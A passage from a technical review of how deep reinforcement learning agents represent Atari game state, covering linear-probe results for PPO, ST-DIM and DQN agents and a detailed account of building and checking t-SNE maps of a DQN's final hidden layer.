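| Bowling | 29.8 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| H.E.R.O. | 44,999 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
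| Freeway | 33.5 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Space Invaders | 2,892.5 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,588 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Yars' Revenge | 5,520 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Berzerk | 1,913 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Demon Attack | 428,165 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Q\*bert | 30,590 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
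| Asteroids | 489,862 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The PPO features scored lower than the untrained network's in 20 games, the same in Asteroids and higher only in Tennis. Without Tennis, the mean scores would be 0.25 for PPO and 0.39 for the untrained network.

The label-trained encoder gives a sense of scale. Allchin's recovery formula measures how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score a probe covers. Replacing the perfect score with the label-trained encoder's gives

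$$\text{share}=\frac{F-F_{\text{common}}}{F_{\text{labels}}-F_{\text{common}}}$$

where F is the F1 score under test and F_common is the score for always guessing the most common value. For the PPO agents the share is (0.27 − 0.11) / (0.78 − 0.11), or about 24%. For the untrained network it is about 40%.

More than half of the gap between the two means comes from four games in which the agents' average scores were zero or slightly negative: Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Venture and Pitfall. In the other 18 games, the gap is much smaller, with the PPO features averaging 0.29 and the untrained network 0.35.

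### Games without reward

The agent trained on Montezuma's Revenge had an average game score of 0, and a linear probe on its features did no better than guessing the most common value. A probe on the untrained network reached 0.68 on the same frames. The variables were therefore visible in the frames, and even random filters preserved them, but training made them unreadable to the probe.

If an agent never receives reward, the return is always 0, so its network can predict the return perfectly while giving every screen the same features. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that this can happen to value-based agents. The paper tracks feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. Feature rank declined consistently only in games with sparse reward, where the features of several agents collapsed.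 The collapse was most severe in QR-DQN, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns for each action. When a DQN also had to predict artificial random rewards, its feature rank in Montezuma's Revenge rose and it played better, although the extra task could slow learning in complex games with frequent reward.

A low probe score may exaggerate how much information a layer has lost. Anand and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for all their probes. If a layer's activations have shrunk close to zero, the probe needs very large weights to separate them, and training may stop before the weights grow large enough. Rescaling the activations before fitting the probe would help distinguish a layer that has lost the game variables from one that still encodes them at a small scale.

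### Strong play with low probe scores

The Pong agent averaged 21 points, the highest possible score, so sparse reward cannot explain why its features had an F1 of only 0.09, about the same as the untrained network's 0.10. In Boxing, where a knockout counts as 100 points, the agent averaged 93, but its features had an F1 of 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the untrained network. The Pong agent could hardly have won every point without responding to the ball, so the ball's position must have influenced its features in some form.

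The score may be low partly because the probes must predict each variable's exact byte value. In *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari*, Tupper and Neshatian judge that about three quarters of the AtariARI variables are numerical and better suited to regression than to classification. A Pong agent can return the ball with any part of its paddle, so it may need the ball's height only to within a few pixels.

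Another possibility is that the features hold the positions in a form the probe cannot use. Tupper and Neshatian give a clear example from Boxing, although they studied autoencoders rather than agents. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, then redraws it from that list. Theirs redrew both boxers in the right places, so the list must have contained their positions. But the probes never reached an R² much above 0.6 for those positions, even though they had a hidden layer and the score gave credit for near misses.

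Random features also contain enough information for an agent to play expert Pong. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained PPO agents whose convolutional layers kept their initial random weights, so that only the later layers learned. The follow-up paper, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, reports that five such agents finished with Pong scores between +16 and +20. They needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero. Yet an untrained network has an F1 of only 0.10 in the test by Anand and colleagues. The two encoders differ, since Norton's took four stacked frames and output 3,136 numbers instead of 256.

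One of these agents finished with a score of +18.8 with only three of the 64 units in its first trained layer still active, so everything it used from the current screen passed through three numbers. A linear regression on three numbers cannot recover all six of Pong's labelled variables if they vary independently. A probe of that layer would therefore fail to recover some of them, even though the agent plays at expert level.

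Norton first took the small number of active units as a sign of how simple Pong is, but withdrew that conclusion in the follow-up. Subtracting the average screen from every input raised the number from 3–6 to 59–63 with the same game and encoder, so having only three active units does not mean that Pong requires only three variables.

In Breakout, Norton's results are also evidence against treating a higher probe score as a sign of better features for play. The untrained network's features scored 0.34 on the probe, compared with 0.23 for the PPO agent's. But when the emulator randomly repeated some actions, Norton's frozen-encoder agents scored only 49 to 63 in the game, even after training that introduced the repeats gradually, while an agent with a trained encoder scored 298. Training had made the encoder more useful for playing Breakout, and the PPO result suggests that it can do so while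 making the labelled variables harder to decode. This comparison is only suggestive because the agents in the two studies had different architectures and training.

In Tennis, the PPO features scored 0.66, more than the label-trained encoder's 0.61, although the agent lost its matches by an average of 4.3 points. Reward training can therefore produce features from which a linear probe recovers much of the state. It is unclear why this happened only in Tennis, and the appendix gives only one average for each game.

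### What the same encoder can represent without reward

ST-DIM, the method that Anand and colleagues developed, trains the same encoder without rewards or labels. The encoder receives a frame and has to pick out the true next frame from a batch of candidates. It makes this choice separately for many small patches of the screen. For the patch at position (m, n), the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp g_{mn}(x_t,x_{t+1})}{\sum_{x'}\exp g_{mn}(x_t,x')},\qquad g_{mn}(x_t,x')=\phi(x_t)^{\top}W\phi_{mn}(x')$$

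Here φ(x_t) is the 256-number summary of the current frame, φ_mn(x′) describes one patch of a candidate frame, and W is a learned matrix. The sum is over all candidates. With 64 equally plausible candidates, the loss is log 64, about 4.2, and it falls to about 0.1 when the model gives the true next frame a probability of 0.9. A second loss compares each patch of the current frame with the same patch of the next one.

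Comparing patches helps most with small objects. A ball covers so few pixels that an encoder can identify the next frame fairly well without representing the ball, but the ball may be the only thing that changes within its patch. On frames from random play, ST-DIM had an F1 of 0.51 for small objects, while a version that compared only whole-frame summaries had 0.37.

On the PPO agents' frames, ST-DIM had a mean F1 of 0.62, which is about 76% of the distance between guessing and the label-trained encoder. These are its scores by category:

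| Category | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Small-object position | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Other-object position | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In Pong, linear probes reached 0.79 on ST-DIM features and 0.09 on PPO features. A vector of 256 numbers can therefore encode the positions and scores linearly and precisely enough for exact-byte scoring, but PPO's reward training did not produce such an encoding.

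ST-DIM also captures some variables better than others. It does best on the score, clock and lives, which help to tell one moment of a game from another. On random play in Boxing, its F1 was 0.92 for the clock but only 0.56 and 0.37 for the player's x and y positions. Contrastive predictive coding, an older method, had an even wider gap, with 0.79 for the clock and 0.19 and 0.04 for the positions. The clock is so useful for recognizing the next frame that an encoder can learn little about the boxers. ST-DIM's F1 scores are a good benchmark for what the layer can represent, but different variables matter for an agent trained to land punches.

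Later reward-free encoders have scored higher. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIM-UA, which gives ST-DIM several output heads and trains it to choose confidently between them. DIM-UA averaged 0.75 on 19 games, compared with 0.72 for ST-DIM. *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2024) introduced its successor, DIM-C+, which adds a loss term that encourages the heads' outputs to spread out. DIM-C+ averaged 0.78 on the same games.

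Both methods used 16,384 output units during training instead of 256, and both papers took their frames from random play, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 0.27 for PPO. ST-DIM with 16,384 units averaged only 0.70, largely because it failed in Freeway, so the extra units alone did not produce the improvement.

A third method shows that an encoder trained on the labels can give a poor upper bound on the information in the frames. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) hid 40% of each screen behind random noise. An encoder trained on the labels then had a mean F1 of 0.33, while one that first learned from masked frames without labels had 0.64. The masked screens therefore contained information that training on the labels failed to extract. The shares of 24% and 40% given earlier are likewise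 relative to one encoder, not to everything the frames contain.

### Probe scores and learning

There is only weak evidence from Atari that encoders with higher probe scores produce better agents. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared pretrained encoders on Boxing, Seaquest, Frostbite and Demon Attack. The rank correlation between an encoder's average F1 on the RAM labels and the later performance of agents using it was 0.527, not statistically significant. Scores from a probe that predicted reward instead had a significant correlation of 0.782 with agent performance.

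Outside Atari, *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) found a much closer relation between probe accuracy and performance in agents that solve sliding-tile puzzles from images. Agents with higher probe accuracy tended to need fewer steps to reach 80% success, with a correlation of −0.81. The arrangement of the tiles is the whole problem in a sliding puzzle, while the Atari labels mix variables that matter for play with others that may not, such as the printed score. This may help explain why average probe accuracy predicts performance poorly in Atari.

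### How far the PPO result reaches

PPO scored 0.27 and ST-DIM scored 0.62, though both used the same encoder and received one frame at a time. Neither the size of the layer nor the lack of stacked frames can therefore explain the difference. Because it used single frames, the test is limited evidence about a standard DQN, which receives four.

Exact-byte scoring affected both networks, but perhaps not equally. Picking the true next frame from similar candidates can depend on a one-pixel shift, while choosing an action often does not. Anand and colleagues did not report a regression probe on the PPO features, which would show how much of the gap comes from those features encoding position more coarsely.

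They also did not break down the PPO scores by category. Losses mainly in the printed score and distant objects would fit the view that reward training discards information that does not help predict return, though that view needs its own test. Large losses in the position of the player's character would be harder to explain that way.

The most important limitation is that PPO is not value-based. A DQN has to estimate a separate Q-value for every action, which could lead it to keep more of the state or different parts of it. Anand and colleagues call their results "preliminary" and ask for a thorough investigation across other policies and models.

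### A standard DQN and two self-play DQNs in Pong

In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) probed value-based agents. Their standard DQN trained for 45 million steps against Pong's built-in opponent and learned a "kill shot" towards the upper or lower part of the screen, which that opponent could not return. To find out whether tougher opponents would lead a DQN to learn more about the game itself, the researchers trained other DQNs against past versions of themselves.

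In one training scheme, *Pool*, the opponent was chosen at random from a queue of five earlier versions of the agent, and a new version joined the queue every 250,000 steps. In the other, *Chainer*, each agent trained against its immediate predecessor until it averaged more than 15 points over ten matches, and then became the opponent for the next agent. The first opponent was the standard DQN. The resulting agents beat the standard DQN by about 20 points in a game to 21.

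The probe was a linear regression that used the 512 activations of the final hidden layer to predict the height, from 0 to 82 pixels, at which the ball would reach the agent's side of the screen. It was trained on 10,000 frames and tested on 10,000 others, all from the last 30 steps before the ball arrived.

| Agent | Mean squared error | Typical error in pixels | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN, 45 million steps | 277 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
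| Pool, 25 million steps | 212 | 14.6 | 0.55 |
| Chainer, seventh agent in the chain | 202 | 14.2 | 0.57 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The R² values that He and colleagues report imply that always guessing the average landing height would give a mean squared error of about 470, or a typical error of 21.7 pixels. The probe on the standard DQN therefore reduces the typical error by less than a quarter. He and colleagues instead compare their results with an error of about 1,600 for random guessing, but that is the squared error of guessing the middle when the ball lands at the very edge.

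The landing height is hard for a linear probe to predict because it depends on the ball's position, speed and direction, and a bounce off the top or bottom wall reverses the relation between the ball's direction and where it lands. Even if a layer encoded the ball's current position and velocity in perfect linear form, a linear probe could still fail to predict the landing height exactly. The R² of 0.41 measures how well the probe recovers a prediction that would be useful for choosing the next move, and it is little evidence of how well the DQN represents the ball's current position.

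The study has no random-network baseline, so it does not show how much of the 0.41 comes from training. Random encoders can preserve the ball's current position very well, and just before impact the ball's height is almost the same as its landing height. The probe could also be using the position of the agent's paddle, because a good player moves it to where the ball will arrive.

The differences between the agents are more informative than the individual values. The three results imply almost the same variance in landing height, which suggests that the probes used the same or very similar frames. Longer training cannot explain the self-play agents' advantage, since the standard DQN had the most experience. He and colleagues conclude that adversarial training produces features that capture more of the game's dynamics. The gap between 0.41 and 0.55 is reasonable evidence for this, but the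 gap between 0.55 and 0.57 could easily be chance, because there is only one result for each scheme and no measure of spread across repeated runs.

If this conclusion holds, how much of the game state a DQN's final layer represents depends on the agent's opponents as well as the learning algorithm. The agent needed only one reliable shot to beat the built-in player, but predicting more of the ball's path became useful when an opponent returned that shot.

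### The missing test on DQN and Rainbow

Few studies have probed DQN or Rainbow for state variables, and neither agent appears to have a counterpart to the 22-game PPO table. Work on their features since 2022 has mostly used other methods. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured general properties of Rainbow's convolutional layers on Atari, such as feature diversity and how close to perpendicular the activations for different screens are. These properties do not show whether the ball or the number of lives can be decoded.

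In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie used a sparse autoencoder to study a small DQN for Ms. Pac-Man. This network rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, which a researcher then tries to interpret. It can find features that nobody thought to label, whereas a probe tests for a variable chosen in advance. The RAM-label probes in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* cover only the world models IRIS and DIAMOND.

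A DQN may lose some detail about the game state. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) notes that training may give very different states similar features. This may not hurt the DQN's own play, because the weights of its output layer adjust to those features during training. But it causes problems when another linear model has to learn a related task from the same features. A linear probe is in a similar position because it also relies on features learned for another purpose.

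*An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) covers trained DQN and Rainbow agents and uses the console's 1,024 bits of memory in its analysis. To test directly what these agents represent, an experimenter could add the AtariARI labels, probe each agent's final hidden layer and repeat the probe on an untrained copy. Rainbow has two hidden layers of 512 units before its outputs, one for the overall value of a situation and one for the advantage of each action. Both would need probing, because a variable missing from one could still be present in the other.

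## Making a t-SNE map of the final hidden layer and checking it

A linear probe can test only variables for which the experimenter has labels. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) maps the activations without labels, and the researcher adds them afterwards as colours. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). Mnih and colleagues published such a map with the original DQN, and t-SNE plots soon became common in papers on deep reinforcement learning (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2018).

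### From distances to positions

For a standard DQN, the input to t-SNE is one list of 512 activations, x, for each game state. The algorithm first turns the distances between these lists into probabilities. For state i, it centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on x_i and gives every other state j a share that falls with distance:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

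The Gaussian's width σ_i is narrower for states in crowded regions and wider for isolated ones. The user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the σ_i that gives each state's probabilities that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the probabilities' entropy in bits. It works as a smooth count of neighbours, so a state with exactly 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

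t-SNE then combines the two directions into one similarity per pair, p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2n, where n is the number of states. Each state's similarities add up to at least 1/(2n), so even an isolated state has some influence on the map.

On the plane, each state has a position y, and a different formula gives the similarity of two positions:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

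This is a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. It has a heavier tail than a Gaussian, meaning that it falls more slowly at large distances. These are the values before division by the sums:

| Distance | Gaussian with σ = 1 | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.1 |

Under the Gaussian, a state at distance 1 is 55 times as similar as one at distance 3, but under the Student-t it is only 5 times as similar. If the nearer state stays at distance 1 on the map, the other has to move out to a distance of about 10.4 to restore the ratio of 55. t-SNE therefore stretches moderate distances, which makes room on the plane. Room is scarce there because 11 points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. An earlier version of the method used Gaussians on the map too, and it crowded the points together in the middle.

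The algorithm starts from random positions close to the origin and moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the map's similarities match the original ones:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two points attract each other when p_ij is larger than q_ij and repel each other when it is smaller. t-SNE keeps near neighbours together much more strongly than it keeps distant states apart. A close pair that the map pulls apart, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.0001, adds 0.0023 to the sum. A distant pair that the map places close together, with the two values swapped, has a term of −0.0002, and the only penalty is that the extra similarity given to this pair leaves less for the others.

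### The recipe for a DQN

Zahavy and colleagues had trained DQNs play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and recorded 120,000 states for each game, or more than two hours of play at 15 decisions a second. For each state they saved the 512 activations of the final hidden layer, the Q-values and the game image.

Before running t-SNE, they reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This saves time and removes some noise, but PCA can drop a variable that changes the activations only slightly, even if the output layer uses it.

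Standard t-SNE compares every pair of states, and 120,000 states form 7.2 billion pairs, even with only 50 numbers per state. Zahavy and colleagues used a faster version from *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (van der Maaten, 2013). It computes similarities in the original data only between each point and its nearest neighbours, whose number is three times the perplexity. It also treats a distant group of map points as a single point when computing repulsion. With this version, van der Maaten mapped 70,000 handwritten digits in 645 seconds, which would have taken days with standard t-SNE. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) give the other settings for the same three games as 3,000 steps and a perplexity of 30.

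Consecutive states in a game look alike, so with a perplexity of 30, a state's 30 effective neighbours could all come from within a second of it. Part of the map may then consist of threads that each follow one stretch of play, regardless of what the network has learned.

The researchers then coloured the points by predicted value, by time, and by features that they extracted from the emulator's images with hand-written code rather than from RAM labels. For Breakout, these features were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether a tunnel led through the wall, which they approximated by checking for a column without bricks. For Seaquest, the features included the oxygen level, the number of divers and the number of lives. Clicking on a point showed the game image and a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the predicted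 value. The researchers used these tools to look for what the states in each part of the map had in common.

Colouring by predicted value is weaker evidence than it looks. Because Q-values are weighted sums of the activations, any two states s and s′ with activations x and x′ satisfy

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|\le\|w_a\|\,\|x-x'\|$$

where w_a is the list of output weights for action a. States that are close enough in the final hidden layer must have similar Q-values, and this is just as true of an untrained network. Smooth shading by value mainly confirms that the map has kept neighbours together. The oxygen level is not an output of the network, so a region of uniform oxygen is more informative, unless oxygen simply rises and falls with the predicted value.

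### Clustering the map automatically

Reading a map by eye is slow and subjective, and Baram and colleagues concede that the earlier claim to have found skills on the maps had no quantitative support. To address this, they used an automatic method, the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), which the longer version of the paper by Zahavy and colleagues also uses. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. A SAMDP replaces the single states with clusters of game states and the single actions with "skills", each defined as a move from one cluster to another.

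The clustering uses three numbers per game state, namely its two map coordinates and its predicted value, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary K-means assigns every point to the nearest of K cluster centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The modified version also looks at the w states before and the w states after a point in the same game:

$$c(x_t)=\arg\min_i\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w}\|x_j-\mu_i\|^2$$

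Here x_t holds the three numbers for the state at time t, and μ_i is the centre of cluster i. For example, two centres might lie at 0 and 10 on a line, with three successive points at 2, 6 and 2. Ordinary K-means assigns the middle point to the centre at 10 because it is nearer. With w = 1, the squared distances from all three points add up to 44 for the centre at 0 and 144 for the centre at 10, so the middle point is assigned to the centre at 0, along with the points before and after it.

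The researchers then counted how often play moved from each cluster to each other one. They ignored stays of less than two steps and dropped transitions with a probability below 0.1. They tried every K from 15 to 25 and every w from 1 to 7, and ranked the resulting models on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | relative difference between the values computed from the cluster model and the DQN's average predictions in each cluster | low |
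| Inertia | total squared distance of points from their cluster centres | low |
| Intensity factor | transitions that leave a cluster relative to those that stay inside | low |
| Entropy | how unpredictable the next cluster is, weighted by cluster size | low |

The model's values v satisfy v = r + γᵏPv, where r is the reward collected on the way to the next cluster, k is the number of steps this takes, and P is the table of transition probabilities. The solution is v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The papers print a plus sign instead of the minus, presumably by mistake. To choose a model, the researchers listed the best few on each of the four criteria, then lengthened the lists until one model appeared on all of them. An earlier version, in *Visualizing Dynamics*, by Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), fixed K at 20 and w at 2 and chose the model with the lowest entropy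 from 160 attempts. They reasoned that a nearly deterministic agent in a deterministic emulator should move predictably between clusters.

As a null test, Zahavy and colleagues built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model. This test is easy to pass because successive frames resemble each other, so almost any method that groups similar frames will give tighter clusters and more predictable transitions than random assignment. The predicted value is also one of the three clustering coordinates, which helps keep the value error low. Running the same procedure on an untrained network's activations would be a harder test, because it would show how much of the structure comes from the game's continuity.

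A test on held-out games is more persuasive. The researchers built a model from 100 games and estimated separate transition tables for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. They then followed 60 new games and flagged a game once its transitions looked more like the low-scoring group's. The average reward of the unflagged games was higher than the average for all 60 by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The clusters therefore carry some information about how a game is going, although much of that information may come from the predicted value.

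### Comparing agents through the console's memory

Distances between the activations of two separately trained networks are meaningless, so researchers can't compare the networks by putting both sets of activations on one map. Swapping two units in a DQN's final hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of activations but not the Q-values, and separately trained networks differ in far more than the order of their units. Separate maps are also hard to compare, because rotating or mirroring a t-SNE layout doesn't change its loss.

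Such and colleagues avoid the problem by mapping the console's 1,024 bits of memory, which have the same meaning for every agent playing the same game. Their Atari Model Zoo is a collection of trained agents from seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three training runs each. They pooled the memory states from all the runs on a game, reduced each one to 50 numbers with PCA, and ran t-SNE for 3,000 steps at a perplexity of 30. On the Seaquest map, A2C agents were close to agents trained by evolution strategies, which improve a network by randomly perturbing its weights. Both played in the same mediocre way. Ape-X, a value-based relative of DQN, was in a different region.

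This map shows where agents go in the game, not what their hidden layers represent. Two agents could overlap completely on it even if only one encodes the oxygen level. Distances between memory states are also crude. All eight bits of a position byte change when it goes from 127 to 128, but only one changes when it goes from 0 to 128, so a one-pixel move can count for more than a jump across most of the screen.

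The Zoo also stores 2,500 steps of play for each agent, with matching images, memory states and hidden-layer activations. A researcher can colour each agent's activation map by a variable from the memory states, then compare agents by how well their points separate according to its value.

### What a map cannot show

The size of a cluster on the map has no reliable meaning. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two groups came out about the same size. This happens because t-SNE adjusts the width of each point's Gaussian to the local density.

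Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this layout well, but lower values made the groups look equidistant. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried worked. So even if two Breakout clusters lie at opposite ends of a map, the DQN may not represent those situations as especially different.

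Gaps can also be artificial. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 random points at a perplexity of 2 and got dramatic-looking clumps. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) describes how t-SNE tears a continuous surface where points are sparse, and how the tears move when the perplexity changes. A ball moves continuously across the screen, but if an agent seldom sees it in one part of the screen, the map might split there into two apparent clusters.

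*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that even a perfectly clustered map doesn't reveal how strongly the original data cluster. The argument starts from the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in the Gaussian formula by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Squared distances of 1 and 9 therefore give the same probabilities as 1,001 and 1,009, even though one distance is three times the other in the first pair and only 0.4% larger in the second.

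The silhouette score measures how well clusters are separated. If a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. For any data set, it is possible to construct another with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. Each point's neighbours are in the same order in both data sets. A map can therefore be right about which states are neighbours while greatly overstating the gaps between groups. Running PCA first breaks the exact equivalence, but in experiments, data sets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps.

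Bergam and colleagues also found problems with how t-SNE handles unusual points. It separated 400 points drawn from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, but failed to do so after they added a single point at the centre of the data, which was the nearest neighbour of most of the others. They also proved a limit on how far from the rest any point can appear on a finished map. In a sample of 5,050 bank customers, including 50 fraudsters, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else, while a PCA plot kept most of them apart. In the same way, t-SNE could place a rare game situation with extreme activations among ordinary play.

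Clusters on a t-SNE map can still be informative. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues review, show that t-SNE separates groups that are well enough separated in the original data. Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change the map, and this may help because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly such a constant.

A low final loss doesn't guarantee a good map. Li and Mossel (2026) proved in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if all points are equally far apart, the map with the lowest loss puts them all in one place. Something similar happens to random points on a high-dimensional sphere when every Gaussian has the same fixed width. In practice, t-SNE stops at a local minimum, and the resulting map may look more informative than the one with the lowest loss.

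Scattered colours on a t-SNE map are not evidence that a DQN has discarded a variable, and this is the map's most important limit for studying what the network represents. Suppose the ball and the bricks typically put two states 10 units apart in the final hidden layer, and losing a life shifts the activations by 1 unit in a direction that nothing else affects. Two states with equal lives are then typically 10 units apart, and two that differ by one life are √101, or about 10.05, units apart. The number of lives hardly affects which states are neighbours, so its colours will be scattered over the map, even though a linear probe could read it perfectly.

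### Checks

A structure worth reporting should appear across several random starts and perplexities. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and the other three broke the loop in different ways, while at 50 all five agreed. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting from PCA positions instead of random ones to represent the overall layout better. But runs that share a starting layout will tend to agree anyway, so it is better to vary the sample of games as well. How closely maps from separate samples of the same data should agree is poorly understood, according to *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026).

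Two more maps, one of an untrained network's activations on the same frames and one of the raw input pixels, help to show what training contributed. Both need the same PCA step, perplexity and colours as the main map. The pixel map matters because t-SNE can produce clean groups without a neural network. When van der Maaten and Hinton applied it to the pixels of 6,000 handwritten digits, after PCA, the ten digits separated almost perfectly. If oxygen levels form equally clean regions on a map of Seaquest's pixels, the regions on the DQN's map may reflect only that the oxygen bar is on the screen.

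The most direct check is to find each state's nearest neighbours using the original 512 activations and count how often they have the same label as the state. Neighbours on the map are a less reliable test because they can share labels more often than neighbours in the original data. For the digits, a classifier that copied the nearest neighbour's label made 5.75% errors on the original pixels and 5.13% on a t-SNE map. The silhouette score of any clusters found on the map should also be computed from the original activations, because t-SNE can exaggerate how separate the clusters are.

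The neighbour score should exclude neighbours from the same game, because otherwise it will mostly measure how slowly the variable changes. It should also be compared with chance. If the player has three lives in 80% of frames, two in 15% and one in 5%, two frames picked at random will have the same number of lives 66.5% of the time (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²). A neighbour score of 70% for lives would then be barely above chance, and it would be evidence of learning only if the untrained network and the raw pixels scored lower.

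## What the maps showed in four games

Mnih and colleagues published a map of Space Invaders with the original DQN in 2015, and Zahavy and colleagues published maps of Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman a year later. All four maps show the final hidden layer of a DQN. Neither group compared its maps with a map of an untrained network or of the raw pixels, so readers have to judge how much training contributed to each finding.

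### Space Invaders

Mnih and colleagues let a trained DQN play for two hours, or about 108,000 decisions, and coloured each state by its predicted value, the highest of its Q-values. The value was high for screens full of invaders and for screens with almost none left, and lower for partly cleared screens. The researchers explain this by saying the network has learned that clearing a screen brings a new one full of invaders. Discounting is consistent with this, because points available three seconds from now still count for 0.64 of their full worth. A half-empty screen has fewer invaders to shoot than a full one, and the next wave is further away than on a nearly empty one.

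Screens that look alike mostly landed near each other, as the researchers expected. A few screens that look quite different also landed close together, and the network gave them similar values. Mnih and colleagues attribute this to the orange bunkers, which shelter the player's cannon but matter little near the end of a level. By then few invaders are left to fire at the cannon, and much of the expected reward comes from the next wave, so the network can predict nearly the same return whatever the state of the bunkers.

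This is the most interesting observation from the map, because it can't be predicted from how similar the pictures look. But it is based on a handful of screenshots, and Mnih and colleagues don't report how far apart these states are in the original 512 activations. The layer may also still represent the bunkers, since a variable can shift the activations too little to change which states are neighbours.

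Mnih and colleagues also tested whether the layer's organization holds for another player's games. They fed the network screens from 30 minutes of human play and mapped the final hidden layer's activations together with those from two hours of the DQN's own play. The two sets of points had a similar structure, with overlapping clusters. The researchers concluded that the features generalize to play by others and that the DQN goes through sequences of states similar to those in human play.

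The overlap rules out a failure in which every screen from an unfamiliar player produces unfamiliar activations. It is weaker evidence about what the features encode, because the human and the DQN played the same game against the same background. Even an untrained network could produce some overlap by giving similar activations to similar screens.

### Breakout

The Breakout map of Zahavy and colleagues mainly separates play before the agent has opened a tunnel through the left side of the wall from play afterward. Three clusters cover the digging. In one the ball is heading for the tunnel, in another it is on the right of the screen, and in the third it is bouncing back after hitting bricks. The predicted value rises as the ball clears bricks from the tunnel and peaks when the tunnel opens. Play then moves to four other clusters, which differ in the ball's position relative to the bricks.

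Once the agent enters the digging clusters, it stays in them until the tunnel is finished, and on a three-dimensional version of the map every transition out of them passes through a single point. Zahavy and colleagues therefore interpret the digging as an option, which in reinforcement learning means a multi-step behaviour with its own conditions for starting and stopping. The rules of the game explain some of this pattern. Destroyed bricks don't return until the next screen, so any map that separates walls with a tunnel from walls without one would show transitions only from the walls without a tunnel to the walls with one.

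The separation by ball direction is more informative because, if direction itself separates the clusters, the final hidden layer must be combining successive frames. Probes trained on AtariARI's ball position labels could not have tested this.

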